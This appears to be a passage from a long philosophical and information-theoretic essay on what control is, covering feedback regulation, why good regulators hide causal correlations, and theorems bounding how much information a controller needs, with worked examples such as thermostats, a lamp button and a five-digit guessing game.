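*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2008) rejects the general principle behind the argument that, because neural activity is enough to move an arm, the intention to move it has no control. The paper treats a cause as something that makes the difference between an effect's happening and not happening. Suppose the arm moved after the neurons fired in one particular pattern. Without that exact pattern, a slightly different one might well have realised the same intention, and the arm would still have moved. In that case the intention, rather than the exact pattern, made the difference. But if the slightest change to the pattern would have stopped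 the arm, the difference-maker was the exact pattern. Whether the lower level excludes the higher one therefore depends on the case.

Suppose that, of sixteen equally likely patterns, eight realise an intention to reach and eight an intention to keep still. Choosing a pattern at random produces an information flow of 1 bit to the arm's movement, and so does choosing an intention at random, so information flow alone can't settle which of the two controls the arm. But specifying the pattern takes 4 bits, three of which make no difference to whether the arm moves. The pattern therefore lacks what Woodward calls *proportionality*, which requires a cause to match its effect and leave out irrelevant detail.

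Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that interventionism leads to explanations that are either at too low a level or so general that they are nearly vacuous. Proportionality could lead to the second problem because no description matches the arm's movement better than "being in some state that makes the arm move", which explains nothing. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, uses information theory to make proportionality precise, but a more exact measure of fit does not obviously help here, since the empty description already fits perfectly.

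Proportionality is still useful for choosing between descriptions that we have independent reasons to use. The choice also depends on the behaviour in question. The intention is the better candidate for controlling whether the arm moves, but the neurons are a better candidate for controlling the exact path of each finger, where differences between neural patterns may matter. Anyone who sets the neural pattern also sets the intention, so the two don't compete as Alice and Bob might.

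### Why the avalanche still counts

The causal definition excludes the barometer. It also correctly implies that the village does not control the avalanche, since rearranging the ruins would not change the avalanche. But stopping the avalanche would have saved the village, so under this definition the avalanche controls the village.

Stricter standards for causes don't change this. Ross argues that biologists prefer causes whose control is fast, strong (the cause makes the effect much more probable) and stable (it works across many background conditions). An avalanche meets all three standards. Adding specificity doesn't change the result either. If avalanches came in sixteen equally likely sizes, each leaving a different amount of damage, the information flow to the village would be 4 bits, while an on-off thermostat can pass at most 1 bit to the room.

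By this test, sending a message also counts as control. Changing a weather report changes what its listeners believe, so the sender controls them, even if nobody meant to persuade them. The test agrees with Krippendorff's broad definition, but unlike Arbib's, it doesn't require a purpose.

Unlike the avalanche, the thermostat is affected by what it controls, since the room's temperature moves its switch. The causal definition cannot capture this difference, because do(C=c) removes every arrow into the controller, including the one from the target.

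## Regulation: holding a variable steady against disturbance

A narrower definition of control requires the target to influence the controller. Under this definition, one system controls a variable in another if it senses the variable and acts to keep it near a certain value while other influences push it away. That value is the *reference value*, and an influence that doesn't come from the controller is a *disturbance*. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, the reference value is 20°C, and an open window is a disturbance.

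In his reply to Benson-Tilsen, Kennaway lists five things that control requires:

1. a variable to control
2. a way of sensing it
3. a reference value for it
4. a range of available actions that influence it
5. a rule that selects an action, given the sensed value and the reference value, so that the action always tends to reduce the difference between them.

The avalanche has no reference value and no such rule. It would not have changed course to hit the village if it had been about to miss. Ice that splits a rock doesn't control the rock either. But Kennaway also describes slateworkers who wet quarried slabs in winter so that the freezing water splits them into thin sheets. The workers control the slate, with the water as their tool, because they do whatever is necessary to get the slate into the form they want.

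The barometer also fails the conditions, since it has no actions that influence the storm. In the message case, the sender meets them only if they observe the message's effect on the recipient. A salesperson who changes their pitch according to the customer's reactions therefore qualifies, while someone who posts a lie and never learns its effect does not.

### Which system controls which

If someone forces the temperature of a room down, the thermostat's switch closes, so the room and the thermostat control each other under the causal definition. The room doesn't control the thermostat under Kennaway's conditions, because the room has no reference value for the position of the switch.

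Turchin and colleagues get the same asymmetry by requiring that the target affect the controller only by changing the controller's representation of it. In a thermostat, a cold room changes the thermometer's reading, and the switch responds to the reading alone. Two systems can also control each other, and Turchin and colleagues treat this as a combination of two one-way relations.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used feedback to separate control from causation. In a debate with Gregg Caruso, which Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022) quotes, Caruso argues that factors beyond our control ultimately make us the way we are. Dennett replies that a person's past doesn't control them, because to do so it would have to monitor their behaviour and adjust its interventions, which is nonsense. Dennett (2019) illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A drone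 pilot can correct the drone's course throughout the flight, but a gunner can't correct a shell's course after firing it.

His earlier definition, in *Elbow Room* (1984), relies on wants instead. Roughly, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. This also excludes the past and the avalanche, which want nothing, but it includes the thermostat only if we are willing to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm.

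Harry Frankfurt (1978), in *The Problem of Action*, used a related idea to distinguish actions from movements that just happen in someone's body. As *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* explains, he thought a movement is an action if the person is guiding it as it occurs, whatever caused it. Behaviour is purposive, in his sense, when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course. He also applied this idea to animals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a spider that directs its own legs as it walks across a table.

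Purposive movement isn't always action, though. When a pupil dilates in fading light, Carter notes, Frankfurt counts the movement as purposive but not as something the person does, because the person isn't guiding it. So finding a regulator inside a system doesn't show that the whole system is the controller.

### Controlling a perception

William Powers built a general theory of behaviour, *perceptual control theory*, on the same feedback loop. According to the theory, organisms vary their behaviour as much as needed to keep what they perceive at its reference value. A driver in a gusty wind constantly turns the steering wheel, while the car's position in the lane, as the driver sees it, barely changes. An observer who described only the driver's hand movements would miss that the driver was controlling this perceived position.

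In *Defining control*, Powers and Leach (1995) went through textbooks and dictionaries with other members of a mailing list and found few definitions that satisfied them. One book defined control as manipulating an object to serve a purpose. Powers objected that this leaves out whose purpose it is and how the manipulation serves it, and that it confuses the means of control with control itself.

By his standard, a thermostat controls the temperature of its own sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only to the extent that the two temperatures match.

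### How good regulation hides causation

Someone who tried to find a good regulator by looking for correlations would probably miss it. Suppose that, without heating or cooling, the weather would make a room's temperature vary around its reference value with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A climate-control unit reduces this to 1 degree. Let D be the effect of the weather, O the effect of the unit's output and V the room's departure from the reference value. Then

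V = O + D.

If the unit leaves a small error, e, that is independent of the weather, its output must be

O = e − D.

Substituting this into the first equation gives V = e. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 100 for D, 1 for e and 101 for O. The correlation between two variables, which runs from −1 to 1, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The only thing O and V have in common is e, so their covariance is 1, and

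corr(O,V) = 1/√(101 × 1) ≈ 0.10,
corr(O,D) = −100/√(101 × 100) ≈ −0.995.

The correlation between V and D is exactly zero. In the records, the room's temperature seems almost unrelated to the unit and completely unrelated to the weather, although these are the only two things that affect it. The unit's output also follows the weather almost perfectly, although the unit may contain nothing that measures the weather. The second equation describes the result of regulation, which a unit can achieve by sensing only V and cooling whenever the room is slightly too warm.

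Mutual information also barely reflects the connection between output and temperature. If D and e have normal distributions, the output shares about 0.007 bits with the temperature and 3.3 bits with the weather. Intervening does reveal the connection. If an experimenter set the unit's output at random, with the same variance as before, the correlation between O and V would be 0.71.

Kennaway (2015) found the same pattern in the simulations in *When causation does not imply correlation*. In the simplest, the controller sensed only V and changed its output at a rate 100 times the size of the error. The disturbance varied smoothly and at random over about a second, and the controller could settle in about a hundredth of a second, so it had plenty of time to respond. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, V varied only about 1/23 as much as the disturbance. Kennaway considered any correlation below about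 0.05 indistinguishable from zero.

| Variables | Direct influence between them? | Correlation in the room example | Correlation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0 | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.995 | −0.999 |

The correlation in the first row of the simulation is near zero because the output's rate of change is proportional to the error, and a quantity that ends where it began has no correlation with its own rate of change. It falls through each level as often as it rises through it, so the two cancel. For the same reason, someone who gets neither richer nor poorer over the years will find no correlation between their average bank balance each month and their net income that month.

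An observer who measured the whole disturbance could add it to the output and recover V exactly, but observers rarely know about every disturbance. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation between V and the output plus the measured disturbance fell from 1 to 0.13, because the unmeasured part still had a standard deviation about seven times that of V. This problem gets worse as the controller improves, because V varies less.

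### Causal discovery without correlation

Many methods for inferring causal graphs from observational data alone assume *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are statistically independent, given some set of others, only if the structure of the causal graph forces them to be. Roughly, if one variable causes another, the two must be correlated. This assumption lets a method leave out an arrow between two variables when it finds no dependence between them.

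In Kennaway's simulation, this reasoning would remove the real arrows into V and wrongly link the output directly to the disturbance. He concludes that no method that assumes faithfulness can work on control systems. Control systems are common in living things, so the problem affects much of biology and psychology.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations are extremely unlikely. If one variable affects another by two routes, the effects cancel exactly only for a vanishingly small set of strengths. *When Dependence Disappears* describes Holly Andersen's reply that the strengths in living systems are not evenly distributed, because mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium make balanced strengths disproportionately likely.

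Kennaway's systems don't need finely balanced strengths, because their correlations stay near zero when the controller's settings change. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that thermostats and similar devices violate faithfulness by design and that these violations don't come from cancelling routes.

Another response is to assume a condition weaker than faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, showed that part of the faithfulness condition can be tested and studied how to draw causal conclusions without the full condition. Kennaway tried one of their weaker conditions on a simulation in which the reference value also varied. The condition required twelve correlations to be nonzero, but six of them were zero. Worse, the data from each of his systems fit some incorrect graph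 perfectly well, so a researcher cannot tell from the data that the assumption has failed.

Weinberger points out a different problem with Zhang and Spirtes's treatment of thermostats. In their graph, the thermostat influences the furnace, but the temperature doesn't influence the thermostat, so it is puzzling how the thermostat could respond to fluctuations.

He is more optimistic than Kennaway about causal inference, provided that researchers match their models to the right time scale. Over minutes, a hot day warms the body and the body responds by sweating. Over hours, the heat may make no difference to body temperature, and a model of hourly averages that shows no effect is correct at that scale. This seems right as a defence of causal models, but it is less helpful to someone who has only hourly records and wants to know whether there is a controller, because the records would look the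 same if the weather simply didn't affect body temperature. More frequent records don't always solve the problem either. When Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller could respond, the output in some of his examples did not correlate with any other variable.

### Disturbing the suspected variable

Powers's *Test for the Controlled Variable* uses a disturbance's unexpectedly small effect as evidence of control. The experimenter chooses a variable that some system might be controlling, disturbs it, and works out how far it should move if nothing opposes the disturbance. If it moves much less, the experimenter looks for another variable whose change counteracted the disturbance, which is probably the controller's output.

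In the room example, suppose someone brings in a heater that could warm the room by 5 degrees. If the temperature hardly changes and the climate-control unit starts removing about 5 degrees' worth of heat, the unit is probably controlling the temperature. The opposing change is important evidence because a disturbance can appear to have no effect for other reasons. In an example from *When Dependence Disappears*, the effect of predators on the growth of their prey has one sign while the ecosystem is collapsing and the opposite sign while it recovers. Averaged over both phases, predators and prey growth look almost independent, although nothing is holding the prey's growth steady.

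The disturbance also has to be one the controller can counteract. A furnace can't compensate for a missing wall, so an experimenter who removed a wall would wrongly conclude that nothing was controlling the temperature.

The variable that stays constant may not be the one the experimenter had in mind. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat senses only its own temperature. Kennaway notes that an experimenter who saw the furnace slow down whenever there was a candle might look for a nonexistent candle detector in the furnace. The experiment supports Powers's view that the thermostat controls the temperature it senses, because the sensor stays at the reference value while the room doesn't.

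Control systems also make ordinary interventions harder. To set a room's temperature from outside, an experimenter has to overpower the thermostat, which puts it in an abnormal state. Otherwise, the intervention is just another disturbance for the thermostat to oppose.

### A marble, a sprinkler and a single choice

A marble at the bottom of a bowl seems to pass Powers's test. If someone pushes it, it moves less than it would on a flat table, and gravity opposes the push. But most people wouldn't say the bowl controls the marble. Kennaway excludes such cases by requiring a controller to draw on a source of energy. A furnace burns fuel to warm the room, but the energy that returns the marble to the bottom came from the push.

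He also notes that a steady push keeps the marble off centre, whereas his simplest controller eventually removes the whole error. That difference can't be what separates controllers from the marble, because another of his controllers, whose output is proportional to the error, leaves a small permanent error when the disturbance is constant. Frankfurt also required that what explains the adjustments differ from what explains the situation that calls for them. This condition might exclude the marble, since the push explains both its displacement and the force that brings it back. But it might then exclude a heating system too, since an open window explains both the cold and the heating that follows.

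A better test may be whether the system can respond to a false reading. A candle held near a thermostat makes it respond to a temperature that the room doesn't have. The bowl has no reading to falsify, because the force on the marble depends directly on where the marble is. This test fits Turchin and colleagues' requirement that the controller respond to a representation, which can be wrong. However, they allow "degenerate" cases of control in which perception or some other component is missing, and the bowl may be one of them.

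A sprinkler on a timer comes on at six every morning, even in the rain. By the causal definition, it controls how wet the soil is, because switching it off would leave the soil drier. But it doesn't regulate the moisture, because it adds the same amount of water however wet the soil is. If rain and sun make the moisture vary with a variance of 100, adding the same amount each day raises the average and leaves the variance at 100. If the owner checks the grass every few weeks and resets the timer, the owner regulates the moisture, though slowly.

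Engineers would still call this control, specifically *open-loop* control, which acts without information about the target's present state. Katsuhiko Ogata's definition of feedback control, which Powers and Leach quote, helps explain why. It covers only unpredictable disturbances, because a designer can compensate for predictable ones in advance, without measurement. A timer that waters for longer in August corrects for summer heat without sensing it. Kennaway insists that no control is possible without sensing the controlled variable, since any disturbance the designer didn't foresee goes unopposed. The disagreement is partly about the word "control", but he is right that the timer's success depends on the weather being what the designer expected.

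The hardest case for this definition is a choice that someone makes only once. Frankfurt's approach helps if the person could still intervene. In an example that Carter discusses, a driver who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction coasts downhill without touching the controls. Frankfurt considers the coasting purposive because the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so. By the same reasoning, the thermostat was controlling the room on the mild afternoon even though its switch never moved.

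It seems obvious that someone who decides whether to blow up a dam controls whether the valley below floods. Kennaway's conditions imply that they don't, because they can't correct anything after the explosion. They do control it under Dennett's 1984 definition, since they could have brought about either outcome, depending on which they wanted. A defender of the regulation view could reply that the person controlled their hand on the detonator, but that doesn't settle whether they controlled the flooding. It would be better to weaken the regulation definition so that it requires some sensitivity to the target without repeated correction. The person would then control the valley if, for example, they would have left the dam alone on learning that people lived below it.

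### Where the reference value comes from

Benson-Tilsen accepted that Kennaway had described a kind of control but said that this didn't answer his question about what determines the directions in which a mind pushes the world. Even if a mind is a control system, we would still need to identify the part that selects actions, the reference value, and the part that compares that value with what the mind senses. We would also want to know where the reference value comes from and where the mind gets the language to state it.

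Kennaway replied that a mind's purposes are its reference values. In Powers's theory, the mind and body consist of a hierarchy of very many control systems, and the output of each level sets the reference values for the level below. For example, the intention to get ice cream might set a reference value for where to walk, which sets others for the position of each leg. The lowest levels, which control muscles and body chemistry, are standard physiology. Kennaway admitted that the upper levels are more speculative and that nobody has even a conjecture about how the hierarchy forms during development.

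The hierarchy explains each reference value by a higher one, so it doesn't explain those at the top. This is a serious gap in a theory of minds, but it matters less for a definition of control, because the reference value is a separate term in a regulator's equations and someone can change it without changing the rest. Benson-Tilsen wanted something similar when he said that an agent's decision-making machinery should still count as a controller after someone replaces its goals. So we don't need to know why a person wants ice cream to establish that they are controlling where they walk. We can block the pavement and see whether they go round.

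## How much information a controller needs

Kennaway's conditions require a regulator to sense the variable it controls, but they don't specify how much information it needs. A thermostat needs very little, since its switch depends only on whether the room is too cold. A pilot landing in a crosswind needs much more. Several theorems set a minimum for the information a controller needs.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

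The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out the earliest of these limits, the *law of requisite variety*, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Variety is the number of states something can be in, usually on a logarithmic scale. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* presents the argument that a regulator that responds in the same way to two different disturbances will get two different results. To cancel every disturbance, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

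Suppose a machine can go wrong in nine ways and its operator has three possible responses. If no response gives the same result for two different faults, each result can follow from at most three of the faults, one for each response. The operator can't reduce the number of possible results below three. On the logarithmic scale, the law is

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where D is the set of disturbances, R the set of responses and E the set of results. K stands for *buffering*, the variety that the system absorbs passively, as thick walls absorb changes in the weather. In the example K is zero, and the law gives log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is the logarithm of three.

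An operator with nine responses still can't fix the machine without knowing which fault has occurred. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* therefore gives the law a second interpretation, that the available information limits how much appropriate selection a regulator can perform.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seem to draw a much stronger conclusion. In their set-up, the system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is a policy giving the probability of each action in each state. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

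To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower H(Z). But an optimal regulator already makes H(Z) as low as possible, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without affecting the results, which leaves one action for each state.

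Conant and Ashby call this function a model, but a function can have the same value for every input. If a lamp had a button that always turned it off, a regulator that pressed the button every time would be optimal and as simple as possible. Its actions would contain no information about the lamp. The theorem also doesn't show that a regulator has an internal part that represents the system or predicts its behavior. It doesn't apply to regulators that are good but not optimal. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models in their sense, although those are needlessly complex.

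Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator that senses only errors can never remove all the variation, but one that senses the cause of the disturbance can in principle. Their example is a cow. One reflex makes the cow generate more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, however, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

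Later theorems come closer to showing that an agent needs a model. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from its policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible set of rules for moving between states is equally likely beforehand. They prove that, for any non-constant reward, observing a deterministic optimal policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those rules. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits.

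That is information about how the environment works, not about its present state. A thermostat's designer has to know that furnaces heat rooms, while the thermostat has to register whether the room is cold now. The rest of this section is about information on the environment's present state.

### What the actions allow

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* separates what a controller's actions can do from what the controller knows. A target is *perfectly controllable* from a state x if, for every state x′, the controller has some state that would take the target to x′ with certainty. In terms of entropy, this means that some probability distribution over the controller's state C gives every x′ a positive probability and makes H(X′ | x, C) = 0.

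The lamp with one button is perfectly controllable, since either state is at most one press away. Now suppose faulty wiring flips the lamp 10% of the time, whether or not anyone presses the button. Someone who knows the lamp's earlier state (X) and whether anyone pressed the button (C) is still uncertain about its later state (X′) by 0.47 bits. The *control loss* is the smallest value of this uncertainty, H(X′ | X, C), that any policy can achieve. It can't be larger than the entropy of the noise, and here the two are equal.

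Even if the lamp is perfectly controllable, someone who can't see it doesn't know whether turning it off takes one press or none. They also need the lamp to be *perfectly observable*, meaning that H(X | C) = 0. They can then bring it to either state without error.

### One bit of information for one extra bit of order

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how much a controller's information can help when it is incomplete. They measured success by how much the target's entropy falls:

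ΔH = H(X) − H(X′).

For an open-loop controller, such as the sprinkler on a timer, I(X;C) = 0. Let B be the largest fall in entropy that any open-loop controller could achieve with the same set of actions, starting from any distribution of target states. Then for every controller,

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;C).

Each bit that a controller has about the target can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond B.

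The later of the two papers by Touchette and Lloyd gives a proof that takes four steps.

1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller is in one particular state, c. It does the same thing on all of them, so on those occasions it is no different from an open-loop controller. The only change is that the target starts from the distribution p(x | c) instead of p(x). Since B covers every starting distribution, H(X | c) − H(X′ | c) ≤ B.
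2. Averaging over the controller's states gives H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ B.
3. Someone who doesn't know C is at least as uncertain about X′ as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C). Combining this with step 2 gives H(X′) ≥ H(X | C) − B.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives ΔH ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + B. The first two terms on the right are I(X;C).

The theorem also implies something like Ashby's law. A controller's information about the target can't exceed the controller's own entropy, H(C), so H(X′) ≥ H(X) − H(C) − B, where B corresponds to buffering.

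The avalanche shows why the theorem has to include B. It flattens the village however the houses stood beforehand, so the village's entropy falls a long way even though the avalanche had no information about it. Low entropy alone is therefore not evidence that a controller sensed anything.

### The lamp again

The lamp's button is a *controlled-NOT*, an operation that flips one bit if another bit is 1. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. A controller that sees the lamp and presses the button only when it is on always leaves it off. The controller has 1 bit of information and reduces the lamp's entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind controller can press, not press or choose at random, but the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off.

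If the lamp starts out on 90% of the time, its entropy is 0.47 bits. An open-loop controller can keep the entropy at that level by always pressing or never pressing, but pressing at random with probability 1/2 raises it to 1 bit. No open-loop controller can lower the lamp's entropy, whatever the starting distribution, so B = 0 and the theorem becomes ΔH ≤ I(X;C).

If the controller's sensor misreads the lamp 10% of the time, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, the sensor provides 0.53 bits of information. A controller that presses whenever the sensor reads "on" leaves the lamp off 90% of the time, which lowers the lamp's entropy by the same 0.53 bits.

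With the same sensor and a lamp that is on 90% of the time, the readings still provide 0.21 bits, but they don't help. If the sensor reads "on", the lamp is almost certainly on, so pressing is still the best choice. If it reads "off", the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so pressing works as well as not pressing. Pressing only when the sensor reads "on" therefore leaves the lamp on 10% of the time, the same as always pressing.

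How a controller uses its information can also matter. Suppose an object is a random distance from its target position, and a sensor measures that distance with an independent error of the same variance. If the distance and the sensor error are both normally distributed, the reading provides half a bit of information about the distance. A controller that moves the object back by the full reading removes no entropy, because it replaces the object's error with the sensor's. Moving the object back by half the reading instead halves the variance, which removes half a bit of entropy, as much as the reading provided.

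### A game with five binary digits

In the following game, the theorem holds but gives a poor estimate of the information. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

A blind player should guess any string except 00000, say 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, because the computer outputs it after picking either 00000 or 11111. Thirty other strings each have probability 1/32, so the entropy is

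(2/32) log₂ 16 + (30/32) log₂ 32 ≈ 4.94 bits.

A player who sees the first digit can copy it and guess 1 for the rest. This strategy guesses two of the 32 possible sequences correctly and reduces the entropy to 4.85 bits. The table extends it to players who see more digits. The last column gives the lower bound on the player's information that an observer could infer from the theorem, knowing only the fall in entropy.

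| Digits seen = bits of information | Final entropy | Fall in entropy | Information the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

In this game, B is 1 bit. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who guessed 11111 would get 00000 every time and remove the whole bit of uncertainty. Under the theorem, a drop in entropy is therefore evidence that a player has seen something only if it exceeds 1 bit.

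Two steps of the proof lose information. The first assumes that every guess could lower the entropy by the full 1 bit. But a player who sees four digits is usually left with two possible strings, such as 10110 and 10111. Guessing 10111 turns the second into 00000, so there are still two possible outputs and the entropy hasn't fallen. Over all the guesses, this accounts for 0.94 bits of the gap between 4 and 1.17.

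The third step discards whatever the guess reveals about the output. When a player who sees four digits guesses 10111 and is wrong, the output is 10110, so an observer who knew the guess could predict the output much better than one who didn't. Discarding this information accounts for the other 1.89 bits. An observer who knew how the output depends on the guess could avoid this loss, but could probably also work out the player's information directly.

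Changing the starting distribution also helps. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, a player who sees the first four digits always guesses correctly. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, so the theorem implies at least 3 bits of information. An observer who can choose the test conditions can learn more than one who has to watch ordinary play.

### When the theorem implies little

A controller needs information to beat B, but information doesn't guarantee that it will. In the game, a player who sees all five digits and changes each one has 5 bits of information and is wrong every time. The output keeps all 5 bits of entropy, which is slightly worse than a blind player could achieve.

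The baseline can also be so high that the theorem is uninformative. Suppose the lamp has a second button that always turns it off. B is now 1 bit, because a blind controller could use that button. A controller that watches the lamp and uses only the original button still needs its information, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, because the lamp always ends up off and the two buttons therefore leave identical records.

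Comparing a controller with the best blind controller from the same starting distribution would be more informative, but the theorem would then be false. In a harsher version of the game, a correct guess still produces 00000, but a wrong one produces a random string other than 00000. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the initial entropy is 4 bits. A player who sees the first four digits can reduce it to 0. A blind player does best by guessing wrong on purpose, which leaves 4.95 bits. Four bits of information therefore improve the result by 4.95 bits.

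The reason, given in the proof, is that once the player sees the four digits, only one string is possible, and a blind player who started with that certainty would also get an entropy of 0. For this game B = 0, so the theorem correctly implies that the player has at least 4 bits of information.

The more basic limitation is that low entropy can be the wrong result. Conant and Ashby's example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. If the only outcomes are hitting and missing, a hunter who misses every time has reduced the entropy to zero. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, but they consider the ability to limit it a prerequisite. Even that is doubtful, because a card player who needs to bluff unpredictably tries to control their play while keeping its entropy high.

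### Aiming at a particular result

A 2026 extension of the theorem replaces low entropy with closeness to a goal, which can be any probability distribution over outcomes. It measures a policy's loss by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the outcomes' probabilities match the goal's and grows as they move further apart. If the goal is a single outcome, the loss in each state is −log₂ of the probability of reaching that outcome, and the policy's loss is the average over the states.

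Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. Staying at home counts as failure. Under the original theorem, staying at home every day removes all uncertainty about the outcome, because the person always fails. This makes B a full bit, so by that theorem even a person who succeeds every day provides no evidence of having looked outside.

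In the new version, staying at home has an infinite loss, and so does always taking an umbrella, which never succeeds on a dry day. The best blind policy is to toss a coin each day, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. A policy with zero loss must have at least as much information as the loss of the best blind policy, so someone who always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

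For a policy that sometimes fails, the extension subtracts the policy's own loss and then a correction. Without the correction, the bound could be too high. Someone who dresses correctly 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of about 0.01 bits, so subtracting only the loss would imply that they have at least 0.99 bits of information about the weather. But if they go out wrongly dressed on the other 1% of days, their choices share only 0.92 bits with the weather. The correction weakens the bound for imperfect policies, but the corrected bound is still an improvement in this example, where the original theorem implied nothing.

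### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation a system can gain by observing one bit. He measures optimisation differently from Touchette and Lloyd. The system receives a randomly chosen goal and follows the best possible policy, and the amount of optimisation is the number of bits the outcome reveals about the goal. For the lamp with one button, a blind controller scores 0 bits, while one that observes the lamp scores 1 bit because it can turn the lamp on or off as the goal requires.

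Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits could add at most n bits of optimisation. A password provides a counterexample. Suppose a machine takes a million-bit message and a 50-bit password, and outputs the message if the password is correct and 0 otherwise. A controller that has observed the password can produce any of the 2^1,000,000 possible messages, which is a million bits of optimisation. A controller that has to guess the password is right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it achieves only about a billionth of a bit. Observing 50 bits therefore adds almost a million bits of optimisation.

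Even a one-bit password would be worth about half a million bits, because a controller that guessed it would get its message through half the time. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* says that one bit can unlock "arbitrarily many", provided that the world is already set up to allow this, which here means that somebody had to build a machine that does so much in response to the password.

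This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which compares the target's entropy before and after the controller acts. Wentworth's measure counts how many different outcomes the controller could reliably bring about as its goal varied. A little information can greatly increase that number while making any one outcome only slightly more certain than B already allows.

### The cost of holding a target steady

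The theorem covers a single action, but most regulators have to keep acting because disturbances keep arriving. In some systems, every available action spreads the possible states further apart, so B is negative. If an unstable system doubles the uncertainty about its position at each step, a controller needs at least 1 bit per step to stop that uncertainty from growing.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, extend this idea to systems that change continuously and at random. They consider a controller that holds a target in a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of the target's states don't change over time. They measure the controller's information by the rate of transfer entropy from the target to the controller's actions. This rate must be at least the rate at which the target's entropy would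 start to rise if the controller stopped.

The reason is similar to Touchette and Lloyd's. In a steady state, the controller has to remove entropy as fast as the target's own dynamics add it. In the model, each action shifts the target's state by some amount, and shifting every state by the same amount leaves the entropy unchanged. The controller can therefore lower the entropy only by acting differently in different states, which requires information about the target's current state.

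Consider a bit that flips at random at a rate of once per unit of time, and a controller that keeps it at 0 for 70% of the time. If the controller stopped, the probability of a 0 would start to fall at a rate of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The entropy would then rise at a rate of

0.4 × ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.34 nats per unit of time.

A *nat* is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.34 nats is about 0.49 bits. Keeping the bit at 0 half the time requires no information, since it would be there that often without control. Keeping it there 99% of the time requires at least 4.5 nats per unit of time, and the requirement grows without limit as the target approaches 100%.

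The policy that meets the bound exactly includes flips in the wrong direction. The controller flips the bit from 0 to 1 at a rate of about 0.43 and from 1 back to 0 at a rate of about 2.3. A controller that never flipped the bit wrongly could also keep it at 0 70% of the time, but it would need more information. Leighton and colleagues show that the best policy reproduces the bit's random flips as they would look if time ran backwards. Such a policy always meets the bound if the random changes don't depend on the target's state, and comes close in many other cases.

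An older result, the *data rate theorem*, gives the minimum information needed to stabilize an unstable system. It gives no useful minimum for a system that is stable but noisy, even if someone wants to hold that system much more precisely than it would stay on its own. The new bound gives the minimum information needed for that precision.

Leighton and colleagues also apply the bound to bacteria, whose direction drifts at random as they swim towards food. Earlier estimates suggest that bacteria use around a hundredth of a bit of information per second to do this. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling to a new direction, which makes much slower progress than the best possible steering with the same information. But bacteria can sense only whether conditions are improving, not which way they are facing. Given this limit and so little information, the best strategy is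 to reverse direction from time to time, more often when heading the wrong way. *Vibrio cholerae*, which causes cholera, swims this way.

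## Possible control: how far an agent's actions could shape what follows

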